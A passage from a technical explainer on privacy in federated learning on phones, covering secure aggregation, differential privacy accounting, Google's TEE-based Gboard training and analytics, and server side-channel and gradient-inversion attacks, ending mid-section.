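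However, phone 3 may only have been slow. If its −8 arrives after the server has rebuilt phone 3's masks, the server can add 11 and read the private update, 3. A malicious server could cause this by falsely claiming that phone 3 had dropped out. Each phone therefore adds an extra mask and shares out pieces of that mask too. If phone 3's extra mask is 6, it sends −2, and adding 11 gives the server 9 instead of 3. For each phone, the survivors reveal pieces of its private key if it dropped out or pieces of its extra mask if it reported, but never both.

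Recovering from dropouts is slow because the server must regenerate the masks each dropped phone shared with every remaining phone. In Bonawitz and colleagues' tests with 500 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, the server needed about 2 seconds of computing time when no clients dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. Traffic grew by a smaller factor. With 1,024 clients and about a million numbers per update, each client sent and received 1.73 times as much data as it would have sent without masks.

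### Collusion and fake participants

Some phones may be colluding with the server. If together they hold t pieces of another phone's secrets, they can unmask its update, so the proof requires fewer than t colluding phones even when the server follows the protocol.

A malicious server can also tell some phones that phone 3 dropped out and others that it reported, hoping to collect both kinds of pieces. To prevent this, the stronger version of the protocol has each phone sign the list of phones that reported. Phones release their pieces only after seeing t signatures on the same list. Suppose n phones take part and c of them collude. An honest phone signs one list, while a colluding phone may sign two conflicting lists, so the server can gather at most n + c signatures. It needs 2t to cheat. The protocol is therefore safe if

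2t > n + c

With 300 phones and 99 colluders, the threshold t must be at least 200, because 2t must exceed 300 + 99 = 399. The server's total then includes updates from at least 200 − 99 = 101 honest phones, but the higher threshold means the round fails if more than 100 phones drop out.

This calculation works only if the phones are real. If the server invents all of phone 3's partners, it has every mask and receives every piece. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assumed a public registry of signing keys, so that phones could check that messages came from other registered participants. Without a registry, the phones must trust the server to pass on their keys honestly at the start. Neither assumption fits zero trust well. A registry would also need a way to check that each entry belonged to a real phone, and it conflicts with Google's decision to let phones take part anonymously. In 2024,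 Daly and colleagues still described a scalable defence against invented participants as an open problem.

### Protocols in which each phone sends one message

In the 2017 protocol, each phone's work grows in proportion to the number of phones. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduced this growth to a power of the logarithm of that number, which made rounds with thousands of phones practical. But phones still had to exchange keys before they could report. If ten suitable phones check in every second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first to arrive will have left by then.

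*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024; published at CRYPTO 2025) removes this wait with a protocol in which each phone sends one message whenever it is ready. The phone encrypts its update under a fresh key and encrypts that key for a small committee, whose members may be other phones or separate servers. The server can add encrypted values without reading them, so it computes an encrypted sum of the updates and an encrypted sum of the keys. The committee decrypts only the sum of the keys.

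In a version simplified to ordinary addition, phones with updates of 5, 7 and 3 might choose keys of 20, 31 and 12. They would send 25, 38 and 15, which add up to 78. The committee would reveal the sum of the keys, 63, and the server would subtract it from 78 to get 15, the sum of the updates.

Willow requires a majority of the committee to be honest, but any number of the contributing phones may be corrupt. If the server might cheat, other parties, called verifiers, check that it counts each contribution at most once. Bell-Clark and colleagues tested the protocol with a committee of 100. For an update of 100,000 numbers, each phone uploaded less than 500 kilobytes, and the server needed 407 milliseconds of computing per phone. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) also needs only one message from each client per aggregation.

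Phones don't need to be listed in a registry to contribute data to Willow. This suits anonymous phones, but it also lets the server add fake participants. Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledged this problem and proposed differential privacy to limit the damage.

Willow's security proof also had a flaw. A corrupt client can copy other phones' encrypted keys and submit the negative of their sum, so that every key except one victim's cancels out. To prevent this, Willow requires each client to prove that it knows its own key without revealing it. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that these proofs must be impossible to fake even for an attacker who has seen other clients' proofs, a requirement missing from the original security argument. WillowFold closes this gap and makes checking much less work. It supports 8 million clients, and a verifier can check the aggregation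 in under a second.

### The definition of differential privacy

Even perfect secure aggregation lets the server see the sum of the updates. If one person in the cohort typed a bank card number, the sum may reveal that someone typed it. The server won't know whose phone it came from, but the number is sensitive even without a name attached. Secure aggregation also produces the same model, apart from rounding, that the server would have trained by reading every update, so anything that model memorises is still in the version sent to everyone.

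Differential privacy (DP) addresses this by adding randomness to the training. Let M be the whole training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Including one person's data can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0, the results don't depend on that person. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so, ignoring δ, an attacker who thought it equally likely that someone was in or out of the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

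The allowance δ needs to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people, because a procedure that published each person's entire history with probability δ could satisfy the definition. With ten million people, it would expose one person on average if δ were 10⁻⁷, and 0.001 if δ were 10⁻¹⁰.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the differential privacy guarantee covers attacks no one has thought of yet. The guarantee also holds however the result is later processed. It doesn't prevent a model from learning facts about people in general. If a model learns that most users who type one phrase follow it with another, it can apply that knowledge to someone who never took part.

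### One record or one user

The guarantee depends on whether D and D′ differ by one record, such as a sentence, or by all of one user's data. On phones, record-level privacy can be weaker than it seems. If someone types 400 messages about an illness, each message may be well protected, but the overall pattern can still reveal the illness. User-level privacy protects all 400 together. Federated learning makes user-level privacy easier to provide because each phone already combines its examples into one update, but a person with two phones then counts as two users.

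Published values of ε can also be based on different comparisons between datasets. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) compares a dataset with a copy in which one record is blanked. If that record is instead replaced with someone else's data, ε and δ can double.

### Clipping and noise

Differentially private training has to limit how far one person can move the model. It does this by clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a chosen limit L. For an update v with length ‖v‖,

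clip(v) = v × min(1, L/‖v‖)

An update of (3, 4), for example, has length 5. If L is 1, clipping multiplies it by 1/5 and gives (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction. Clipping must come after any weighting by example count, because otherwise a phone could exceed the limit by reporting a huge count.

Adding or removing one person can now change the sum by at most L. To hide that change, the system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σL to every parameter, where σ is the noise multiplier. If L is 1 and σ is 5, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 5. Averaging over 1,000 phones reduces this to 0.005 per parameter, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.0005. A federation of millions of phones can therefore have much stronger privacy than a group of twenty hospitals with the same noise in the average, if the guarantee protects one participant, meaning one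 phone or one hospital.

### Who adds the noise

The table compares three ways to add this noise for 1,000 phones. The figures are standard deviations for each parameter.

| Method | Noise added by each phone | Noise in the sum | What the protection relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 5 | 158 | The phone's own software |
| Distributed | 0.16 | 5 | Secure aggregation and enough honest phones |
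| Central | 0 | 5 | A server that adds the noise correctly |

Under local DP, each phone adds noise to its update before sending it, so its owner needn't trust the server. This is the option closest to the spirit of zero trust, but it is also the least accurate. The noise from 1,000 phones adds up to 5 × √1,000, or about 158, which is often too much to train a useful model.

Distributed DP divides the noise among the phones. To give the sum noise with a standard deviation of 5, each of 1,000 phones adds noise with a standard deviation of 5/√1,000, or about 0.16. That is too little to protect an individual update, so the method needs secure aggregation. It also needs the phones to add their share of the noise. If half the participants are fakes that add none, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum falls from 5 to about 3.5.

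Central DP adds the noise once, on the server. It protects people from anyone who receives the finished model, but not from the operator, who can see the sum before adding the noise. The proof also applies only to the algorithm as written, so it doesn't cover a server that has a bug, runs different code or keeps a copy of the exact sum. Checking which code ran requires a separate mechanism, such as attestation from a TEE.

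### Why phones need correlated noise

The standard method of private training, DP-SGD, clips contributions and adds fresh noise in every round. It gets much of its accuracy from random sampling. If the server secretly picks 1,000 people from a million in each round, an attacker can't tell who took part, and the server can cut the noise by a factor of roughly 1,000 for the same guarantee. This doesn't work with phones, because the server has to choose from whichever ones are available.

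Kairouz and colleagues proposed DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which doesn't need random sampling. The current model depends on the running total of all updates so far. If each round added independent noise, the noise in that total would keep growing. DP-FTRL correlates the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels some of the earlier noise.

The server keeps a tree of noisy partial sums, which cover single rounds, pairs of rounds, groups of four, groups of eight and so on. The total after seven rounds is the sum for rounds 1 to 4, plus the sum for rounds 5 and 6, plus the sum for round 7, so it contains three pieces of noise instead of seven.

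Each round's data now appears in several sums, so each sum needs more noise. In a run of 1,024 rounds, every round appears in 11 sums, and each sum needs 11 times the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The total after 1,023 rounds uses ten of these sums, so its variance is 10 × 11 = 110 units, compared with 1,023 for fresh noise, and its standard deviation is about a third as large. In a run of eight rounds, the tree would do worse.

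The privacy proof for DP-FTRL holds for any order in which the phones arrive, even one an attacker chooses. In experiments by Kairouz and colleagues, DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD without sampling at every level of privacy, and more accurate than DP-SGD with sampling when ε was moderate or large.

Later methods search for better patterns of cancellation than the tree. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, describe them as matrix factorisations. Let G list the combined updates from every round, and let A be the matrix that turns them into running totals. The designer splits A into two matrices, A = BC, and draws independent noise Z. The noisy totals are then

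B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ

C determines how much of each person's data needs hiding, and B determines how the noise spreads through the totals. A computer can search for the pair that gives the least noise for a given level of privacy, but that pair doesn't always produce the best model. Storing old noise also takes memory. *DP-λCGD* (2026) uses essentially the same amount of memory as DP-SGD, and its accuracy is competitive with methods that store far more.

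Cancelling old noise is easy for a central server but hard for phones, which may take part only once and so can't cancel their own noise later. This is one reason distributed DP remains less accurate than central DP.

The proofs also need a limit on how often each phone can take part and a minimum number of rounds between its contributions, because repeated contributions need more noise. In the first published version of their paper, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that, in one variant, a user could contribute to the same partial sum more than once when training passed over the data several times. After they corrected the theorem and redid three of their four experiments, DP-FTRL needed a larger ε to overtake DP-SGD with sampling.

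### Measuring privacy loss with zCDP

Training runs for thousands of rounds, and adding up an ε for each round greatly overstates the total loss. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a measure that adds up more accurately, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). It uses a single number, ρ, and smaller values mean more privacy. A procedure M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every α greater than 1,

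D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If one procedure has ρ = 0.2 and another has ρ = 0.3, using both on the same data gives ρ = 0.5. Groups of records are harder to protect because k records together have a loss of k²ρ, so a record-level ρ of 0.01 becomes 4 for a user with 20 records.

To convert ρ to ε, consider the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely a result is with one dataset than with the other. Under ρ-zCDP, the chance that this loss exceeds ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting that chance equal to δ gives λ = 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), so

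ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is about 23.03. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 11.51, whose square root is 3.39. Doubling that and adding 0.5 gives an ε of about 7.3. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the same training has an ε of about 5.3, so two values of ε are comparable only if they use the same δ. The formula slightly overestimates ε. For Google's highest reported ρ of 1.86, it gives about 14.9, but the company reports 13.69.

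An ε of 7.3 can exaggerate the typical risk, because its factor of nearly 1,500 (e^7.3) allows for extremely rare results. For example, a single release with a noise multiplier of 1 also has ρ = 0.5. Pillutla and colleagues show that telling whether one person's data was included in such a release is at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If both were equally likely, even the best guesser would be right only about 69% of the time. An ε of 7.3 is still a weaker guarantee than an ε of 1 at the same δ.

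### Private models can still be wrong

Neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy guarantees that a model is correct, since even a useless model made entirely of random numbers would be perfectly private.

Bonawitz and colleagues noted that their protocol accepts whatever numbers a phone sends. An operator may notice an absurd total and run the round again with other phones, but would struggle to notice a phone that had doubled its real values. In 2017, a cryptographic proof that one phone's values were in range would have taken more resources than the entire protocol. Clipping doesn't solve this by itself, because under secure aggregation the phone has to clip its own values. A hostile phone that skips this step mainly weakens its own privacy, but it can shift the model much further than the limit L allows.

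Differential privacy can also make a threat detector less useful, because it limits what the model can learn from any few phones, and a new attack may first appear on only a few. With L = 1 and σ = 5, three phones that have encountered the same new malware can move the sum by at most 3 per round, less than the standard deviation of the noise.

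## What deployed systems on Android and other phones show

Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-documented use of federated learning on private phones. Google first trained Gboard's models from updates that phones computed locally. Phones now upload encrypted training data, which trusted execution environments (TEEs) on servers process.

### Gboard's earlier system

In the earlier system, phones computed updates in rounds and the server averaged them. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, describes a multi-year effort to add secure aggregation and differential privacy to this process.

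The privacy guarantee depended on how often each phone took part, which Google could control only loosely. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues explained that engineers set a waiting period, such as 144 hours, before a phone could contribute again. They had to fit this period to people's daily phone-charging cycle, or too few phones would be available for a full cohort. They could calculate only afterwards, from the timestamps, how many times a phone might have contributed and how many rounds had separated its contributions.

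Phone owners could opt out of training. With substantial effort, they could also inspect their phone's software to see whether it applied secure aggregation. They could not check the server's program, even though the differential privacy guarantee depended on noise that the server added.

Other Google apps have kept the older design. In mid-2026, Google's help page for its Messages app still described phones sending summaries of model changes using secure aggregation to improve features such as suggested replies.

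### How phones now hand over their data

The new system separates collecting the data from training on it. Daly and colleagues describe the process for Gboard, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, give more detail on the parts it shares with Google's federated analytics. It works as follows:

1. Engineers write the training program and put it in an access policy, a file that lists everything allowed to process the data. The policy also contains hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the server software that may run the program. Google publishes the policy in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed.
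2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key management service, which runs in TEEs. The phone checks the service's attestation and confirms that the log contains both the service's software and the access policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them. It doesn't train anything or wait for other phones.
4. Later, a server TEE asks the key service for the decryption key. The service compares the TEE's attestation with the policy and releases the key only if they match.
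5. That TEE runs the training program and shares the work among other TEEs after checking their attestation too. Google's engineers receive only the models that the program releases, which contain the noise needed for differential privacy.

Raw training data therefore leaves the phone, although in encrypted form. The owner's protection used to be that the text stayed on the device, and is now the ability to verify which programs can decrypt it. Google's researchers had prepared for this change in 2024 by redefining federated learning around a client's control over its data, however the phone and server divide the work.

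As of June 2026, Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* still stated that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". By then, Gboard had been uploading some typed words in encrypted form for more than a year to discover new vocabulary. An ordinary user would take the sentence to mean that the text stays on the phone, though Google might reply that nobody at the company can read the uploads. The same page noted that federated learning is on by default.

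The key service also has to stop the operator from running a program repeatedly, because if the noise differed each time, the operator could average the results and remove much of it. For example, if a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206, it may restart from work saved in rounds 200 to 205. It may not restart from an earlier round, because it would then release the round 200 model again with new noise.

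Keys have expiry dates, after which the service erases them and the uploads become unreadable. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify this, because the service has no fully trusted clock. If the operator sets the clock far wrong, phones reject new keys and stop uploading, so the operator has a reason to keep the time accurate, though a weaker one once it has all the uploads it wants.

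### What the public log allows outsiders to check

Anyone can read the log, including people whose phones don't take part. Outsiders can rebuild the software from open-source code and compare its hashes with the published ones, to check that the code they read is the code a policy permits. An example policy from Daly and colleagues contains the complete training program and a line that caps its privacy loss at a zCDP of 0.58. The log also prevents Google from secretly showing one policy to researchers and a different one to a particular phone.

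The phone checks that Google has published a policy, but not that the policy is good. If Google published a program that added too little noise, phones would accept it, and protection would depend on somebody reading the program and reporting the problem. A zero-trust gate normally refuses a bad request before it goes through, whereas this system makes the request visible. That deters a company with a reputation to lose, but it may not help people whose data the company has already processed.

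Engineers can also keep some inputs secret by loading settings, or private code that processes each user's data separately, while the program runs. An auditor then has to confirm from the public program that the privacy guarantee holds whatever the engineers load. Google supplies the keyboard app that performs the checks on the phone, so a phone owner who distrusts Google entirely would have to inspect that app too.

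### How much the new system improved training

Google's Japanese language model illustrates the difference in coverage. Over 38 days and 3,000 rounds, the older system had 35.5 million devices available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received work from the server, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. For the new system, Google gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Few phones failed partway, because encrypting examples takes much less computation than training on them.

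The six days cover only collection, while the 38 days include training, so the two figures don't compare total speed. The result does show that the new system can learn from many phones that the old one missed. The old system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times. This bias might do little harm to a keyboard, but a threat detector trained the same way would learn least from phones that are rarely idle and on Wi-Fi at the same time, regardless of which attacks they encountered.

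Collecting all the uploads first also lets the training program control when it uses each one. The table compares the two systems after 5,000 rounds of training an English model, with 6,500 phones or uploads in each round.

| | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used one device's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

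The third row follows from the first two. The 5,000 rounds can use 32.5 million contributions, and Google had collected 11.8 million uploads. If the program spreads the work evenly, it uses each upload 2.75 times on average and never more than three times. Going through all the uploads once takes about 1,800 rounds, so uses of the same upload are about that far apart. Because each device contributes fewer times and at longer intervals, the program needs only about half as much noise for the same guarantee.

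A company could arrange the even schedule by copying everyone's typing into an ordinary database, but a TEE lets it do so without giving its staff a readable copy.

Google then tested the English model on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best new model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use, a figure Daly and colleagues recalculated for the same noise method. People typed about as fast with either model and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

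With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the two zCDP values convert to an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. An attacker who started with even odds could correctly guess whether a given phone's data was used at most about 63% of the time for the new model and 71% for the old one. The new model protects users better, although the old one already gave them considerable protection.

The models in these tests were small. Google had trained models of up to 10 million parameters in the new system, using as few as 14 machines. Much larger models may need graphics processors that can also keep data confidential, which Daly and colleagues list as future work.

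### Discovering new words and studying recordings

Google had already used the same approach for federated analytics, which computes statistics from many devices without training a model. One task was to find words that people type but that aren't in Gboard's vocabulary. Sun and Sun (2024) explained in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* that these words can include new terms such as "COVID-19", but also usernames and credit card numbers.

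One of Google's earlier methods used secure aggregation to add up encoded lists of words. The total still included words that only one person had typed. The server was supposed to remove rare words and add noise before anyone saw the list, but an operator could read it before that happened.

Google therefore developed a second method, in which phones help to build words one letter at a time. If "CO" is already a common beginning, a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" votes only for "COV" and adds noise to its vote. Each letter position needs votes from the phones of about 500,000 people, and no one contributes to more than one position, so finding words of up to 15 letters takes about 7.5 million people. Google ran the process several times in English and Indonesian and found words that accounted for 16.8% of the unknown words typed in English and 17.5% in Indonesian. The method would work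 much less well for a language with a few hundred thousand users.

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google used encrypted uploads and trusted execution environments (TEEs) to find 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the voting method took weeks. The privacy guarantee was also much stronger, with an ε of about 1.1 per device per week instead of 10 per device per day.

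The two values aren't directly comparable because the older one is a local guarantee, which held even against the server, while the newer one is a central guarantee that relies on the TEE to hide the uploads. Against people who saw only the finished list, the voting method also had a low ε, which Sun and Sun gave as 0.315 per word. The new system is more useful and easier to audit, but it gives up a guarantee that didn't depend on server hardware.

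*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a later project that analyzes speech transcripts from the Recorder app on Google's Pixel phones. If users have enabled sharing, their phones upload encrypted transcripts. Inside a TEE, the four-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3 sorts each transcript by topic, and only noisy topic counts leave the TEE. At the time of publication, the differential privacy guarantee covered each upload rather than each person, so it was weaker for anyone who contributed several.

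Even with a perfect TEE, an operator can add fake uploads to expose one person's data. Cheu and colleagues give an example that targets the step limiting how much any one upload may contribute to the results. The program sets this limit by picking a typical value from the data. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to one group, "normal", or to two, "normal" and "embarrassing". The operator mixes it with 82 fake uploads that belong to one group and 17 that belong to two. If the program sorts all 100 by number of groups and picks the 83rd value, the result equals Alice's number of groups, so a 2 would reveal that she is in "embarrassing". Google's program adds noise at this step too, so that fake uploads can't isolate one person in this way.

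### SafetyCore and "zero-trust" analytics

The system that comes closest to combining federated methods, mobile security and zero trust is one for Android System SafetyCore, a service that helps apps detect unwanted content. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* gives the sensitive-content warnings in Google Messages as an example. The classifier runs on the phone, and only when an app requests it.

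Google's developers want to measure how well these classifiers work in everyday use without seeing the content that people receive. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 27 May 2026) announced a way to do this. The method is federated analytics rather than federated learning, because it produces statistics about existing models and doesn't train one. Developers would use the statistics to adjust the models, for example by changing the score at which a warning appears.

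In this design, the content stays on the phone, which sends only data about how the classifier performed. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and secure aggregation hides the individual contributions. A small committee of other phones helps decrypt only the total, with noise added for differential privacy. The server does all its work in a TEE running published code, so phones can check that the server follows the protocol.

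Gascón and Raykova don't name the protocol, but it is very probably Willow, which has the same structure and which they developed with Bell-Clark and colleagues. Willow was designed for this kind of task, in which up to billions of phones contribute over a period such as a week. Members of its committee need verified keys if the server might cheat.

The layers protect against different failures. If someone breaks into the TEE, the individual messages are still encrypted. If an operator tries to run different code, attestation should reveal the change. But most of the committee's members must be honest, and Willow does not specify how to choose them. An operator that filled a committee with fake phones could unlock individual messages, so the selection needs protection too.

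Gascón and Raykova define zero trust as reducing the trust that anyone must place in a single entity. Their system applies this to the server, which NIST's model mostly doesn't cover. It doesn't verify that a phone's reports are true, so a compromised phone could still send false results about its classifier.

Gascón and Raykova also want to estimate how often the models correctly identify harmful content, but the announcement doesn't explain what signal Google would use to measure this. A phone can count the warnings it shows, but it has no record of which were correct or of the harmful content the classifier missed. The user's response to a warning might give some indication of whether it was correct.

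The announcement also leaves unclear whether the system has shipped. Gascón and Raykova write that "we're using" it with the SafetyCore team, but a few sentences later they write that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. They don't give the number of phones or reports involved, or any accuracy figures. A month earlier, Google had stated on its help page that SafetyCore doesn't share classification results with the company. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Google has a design for private security statistics, but no evidence that the design has improved anyone's protection.

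### Security features that run on the phone

Many Android security features run AI on the phone, which is easy to mistake for federated learning. A phone can run a model locally even if the company trained it on a central collection of known scams.

Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes Scam Detection for phone calls, which listens for speech patterns common in fraud and warns the user during the call. It is off by default and ignores calls with the user's contacts. Google says the phone doesn't store the conversation or send it elsewhere. The description doesn't mention federated learning.

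Google Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, sends more data to Google. Google (2024) announced live threat detection, a feature that examines on the phone how apps use sensitive permissions and interact with other apps. If an app seems suspicious, the phone can send it to Google for review. This resembles the combination of local scoring and closer inspection that suits rare malware, and it works without federated training.

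Spam filtering in Google Messages is less private than either. According to Google, the phone uses on-device models to check for known spam patterns, but it also uploads any web link in a message to check whether it is malicious. Google may briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages on its own systems and use signals from them to improve its models.

| Feature | Purpose | What may leave the phone |
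|---|---|---|
| Gboard language models, new system | Federated learning | Encrypted training examples |
| Gboard word discovery | Federated analytics | Encrypted words |
| Suggested replies in Messages | Federated learning | Masked model updates |
| SafetyCore statistics | Federated analytics | Encrypted data about the classifier |
| Scam Detection in calls | Detection on the phone | Nothing from the conversation |
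| Play Protect live threat detection | Detection on the phone | Suspicious apps |
| Spam protection in Messages | Detection, mostly on the phone | Links and some unencrypted messages |

There is no public evidence that any of the threat-detection features in this table were trained with federated learning. The documented federated models predict words and suggest replies.

Android is also making some of this traffic visible to its users. *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone's secure sandbox* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in August that a test version of Android could log data leaving Private Compute Core, an isolated part of the system that runs several AI features. Play Protect uses it to detect suspicious behaviour. Users can keep a limited log for up to three days or a detailed one for up to 12 hours. They can use a log to compare what a feature sends with what the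 company has promised, though few are likely to do so.

### Apple and Meta

Apple built a federated learning system and used it to personalise speech recognition for Siri and to improve its QuickType keyboard. It has also used differential privacy in analytics to learn what kinds of scenes people often photograph. The public description of the federated learning system dates from 2021, so it is evidence that Apple could train models this way on consumer phones, but not of how widely it does so now.

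Meta's system, Papaya, falls roughly between Google's two designs. Phones compute updates from their own data and send them whenever they are ready. A TEE on the server, based on Intel's SGX, combines the updates, weighting them to account for phones taking different amounts of time. Meta described the learning system in 2022 and a related analytics system in 2025.

A hardware failure in Papaya would expose individual updates, while one in Google's new system could expose the text itself, as Avent and colleagues had warned. But Papaya still needs phones to do the training, and its server cannot reuse their examples on the schedule that let Google reduce its noise.

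Apple (Private Cloud Compute), Google (Private AI Compute) and Meta (Private Processing) now have separate systems that run large AI models for phones on protected servers. These systems send a user's request to a model and return an answer. They show that the industry is prepared to rely on protected servers for sensitive mobile data, but they don't train a shared model from many people's phones.

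### Attacks on the server's hardware

Encryption in a TEE hides the contents of memory, but an attacker may still learn something from how a program behaves, such as the length of its messages or the amount of memory it uses. Security researchers call these sources of information side channels. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) examines them in Google's own system.

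The first attack uses message length. Suppose Google wants to count which apps people use on which operating systems. Several TEEs each count part of the data and send an encrypted table to another TEE, which adds the noise. An attacker who controls the rest of the server submits fake uploads covering five popular apps on Android, including Reddit, and then adds one real person's upload. In an early version of the software, the encrypted table was 190 bytes long if that person also used Reddit on Android. If they used it on an iPhone, the table needed another row and grew to 217 bytes, so the attacker could tell the two cases apart without decrypting anything.

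The second attack relies on memory use. When a table of running totals fills up, common software enlarges it at predictable sizes. An attacker can send enough fake uploads to nearly fill the table, then add the target's upload. If memory use jumps, the target's data contained something not already in the table. The attacker can see the jump with ordinary monitoring tools on the server.

Google has added random padding to the messages, so that one person's effect on their length is hard to distinguish from chance. The relative overhead shrinks as the table grows, halving when the number of groups doubles. For memory, the researchers propose enlarging the table at partly random moments. Of the two defences, only the padding was in Google's open-source software when they wrote. Both are for queries that count and add, so they don't address leaks from training a model.

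Four other side channels remained open problems: when TEEs communicate, which data they read or write, which instructions they run and when their encrypted memory changes. SNPeek, an attack framework presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, shows how someone with full control of a server can observe several of these in AMD's TEEs. For example, AMD's system always encrypts the same content at the same memory location in the same way, so an observer who can't read the memory can still see whether a value has changed.

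Physical attacks are harder to fix with software. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept traffic between a processor and its DDR5 memory. They recovered an Intel attestation key and extracted secret keys from software in an AMD TEE. Battering RAM, published a few weeks earlier, used a roughly $50 device to attack servers with older DDR4 memory. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks.

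This reply is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but less reassuring if the TEE is supposed to protect people from the company that owns the data centre. A stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine TEE, so a phone or key service could approve it and release data to it. Nothing unusual would appear in the transparency log. An attacker would still need access to the right machine in a guarded data centre, and a company would take a large legal risk by doing this to its own users. But these are the ordinary safeguards of a well-run company, and TEEs were meant to reduce reliance on them.

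The SafetyCore design handles this problem better because it encrypts each contribution separately before it reaches the TEE. Gascón and Raykova argue for these additional layers because they expect researchers to find new side channels. For now, the method works only for sums, whereas Gboard's program has to read the training examples, so breaking into its TEE would expose them. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) proposes another safeguard, in which phones help audit a server that uses TEEs, but this is a research design, not a deployed system.

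### How far to rely on companies' own reports

Google's employees wrote nearly all the accounts of how its systems perform. Their papers contain information that no outsider could have produced, including results from millions of phones and details of the company's security weaknesses. But outsiders can mainly check the published code and policies. They can't repeat the typing experiment or count the phones that never received any work.

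Daly and colleagues tried only one training configuration for each model and, for the live test, reported the best of several new versions. They describe the new system as more accurate, but the live test found no change in typing speed or corrections. Because they compared two complete systems, the test can't separate the effect of the TEEs from that of a better training schedule.

Independent reviews can fill some of the gaps if they cover the relevant parts of a system. NCC Group (2025), a security company that Google hired, spent 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute. Its review excluded AMD's confidential computing platform and the phone apps that use the service. Gboard's training also relies on AMD's technology, and no comparable outside review of Gboard's system seems to be public. Even a favourable review of Private AI Compute would therefore give Gboard users little information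 about the system that handles their typing.

Deploying a system also doesn't show how well it resists attack. Millions of people may use a keyboard without trouble because nobody has tried to corrupt its model, attempts have failed, or an attack succeeded unnoticed. Google's reports include coverage, privacy budgets and typing speed, but not the number of fake phones, rejected contributions or attempted thefts.

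## Experiments on reconstructing phone data from updates

Gradient inversion reconstructs training data from an update. It matters most where phones train models and send back updates, as they do for suggested replies in Google Messages. It matters less for Gboard's newer system, in which updates exist only inside server TEEs.

### Working backwards from an update

In the simplest case, a phone takes a single training step, and its update is a gradient multiplied by a known factor. A gradient is a list of numbers that measure how the model's error would change if each parameter grew slightly. The server knows which model the phone started from, so it can calculate the gradient that any made-up example would produce. An attacker on the server starts with random noise and changes it slightly to bring its gradient closer to the phone's. After thousands of repetitions, the noise may resemble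 the phone's data.

Write x* and y* for the private example and its label, x and y for the attacker's guess, and ∇L for the gradient of the model's error. The attacker looks for

(x̂, ŷ) = arg min d(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x*, y*))

which is the guess that makes the distance d between the two gradients as small as possible. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, measure the distance by squaring the differences, while other attacks compare only the directions of the two gradients. Attacks on photos often add a penalty for speckle, because neighbouring pixels in real photos tend to match. For text, as *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) explains, the attacker adjusts embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, and then swaps each one for the closest real word.

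Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient inversion in 2019, using small networks of an old design. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues recovered larger photos from ResNets, which are more modern networks. These demonstrations are a poor guide to today's risk because many early experiments used simplified networks or idealised training conditions.

### Reading a record exactly

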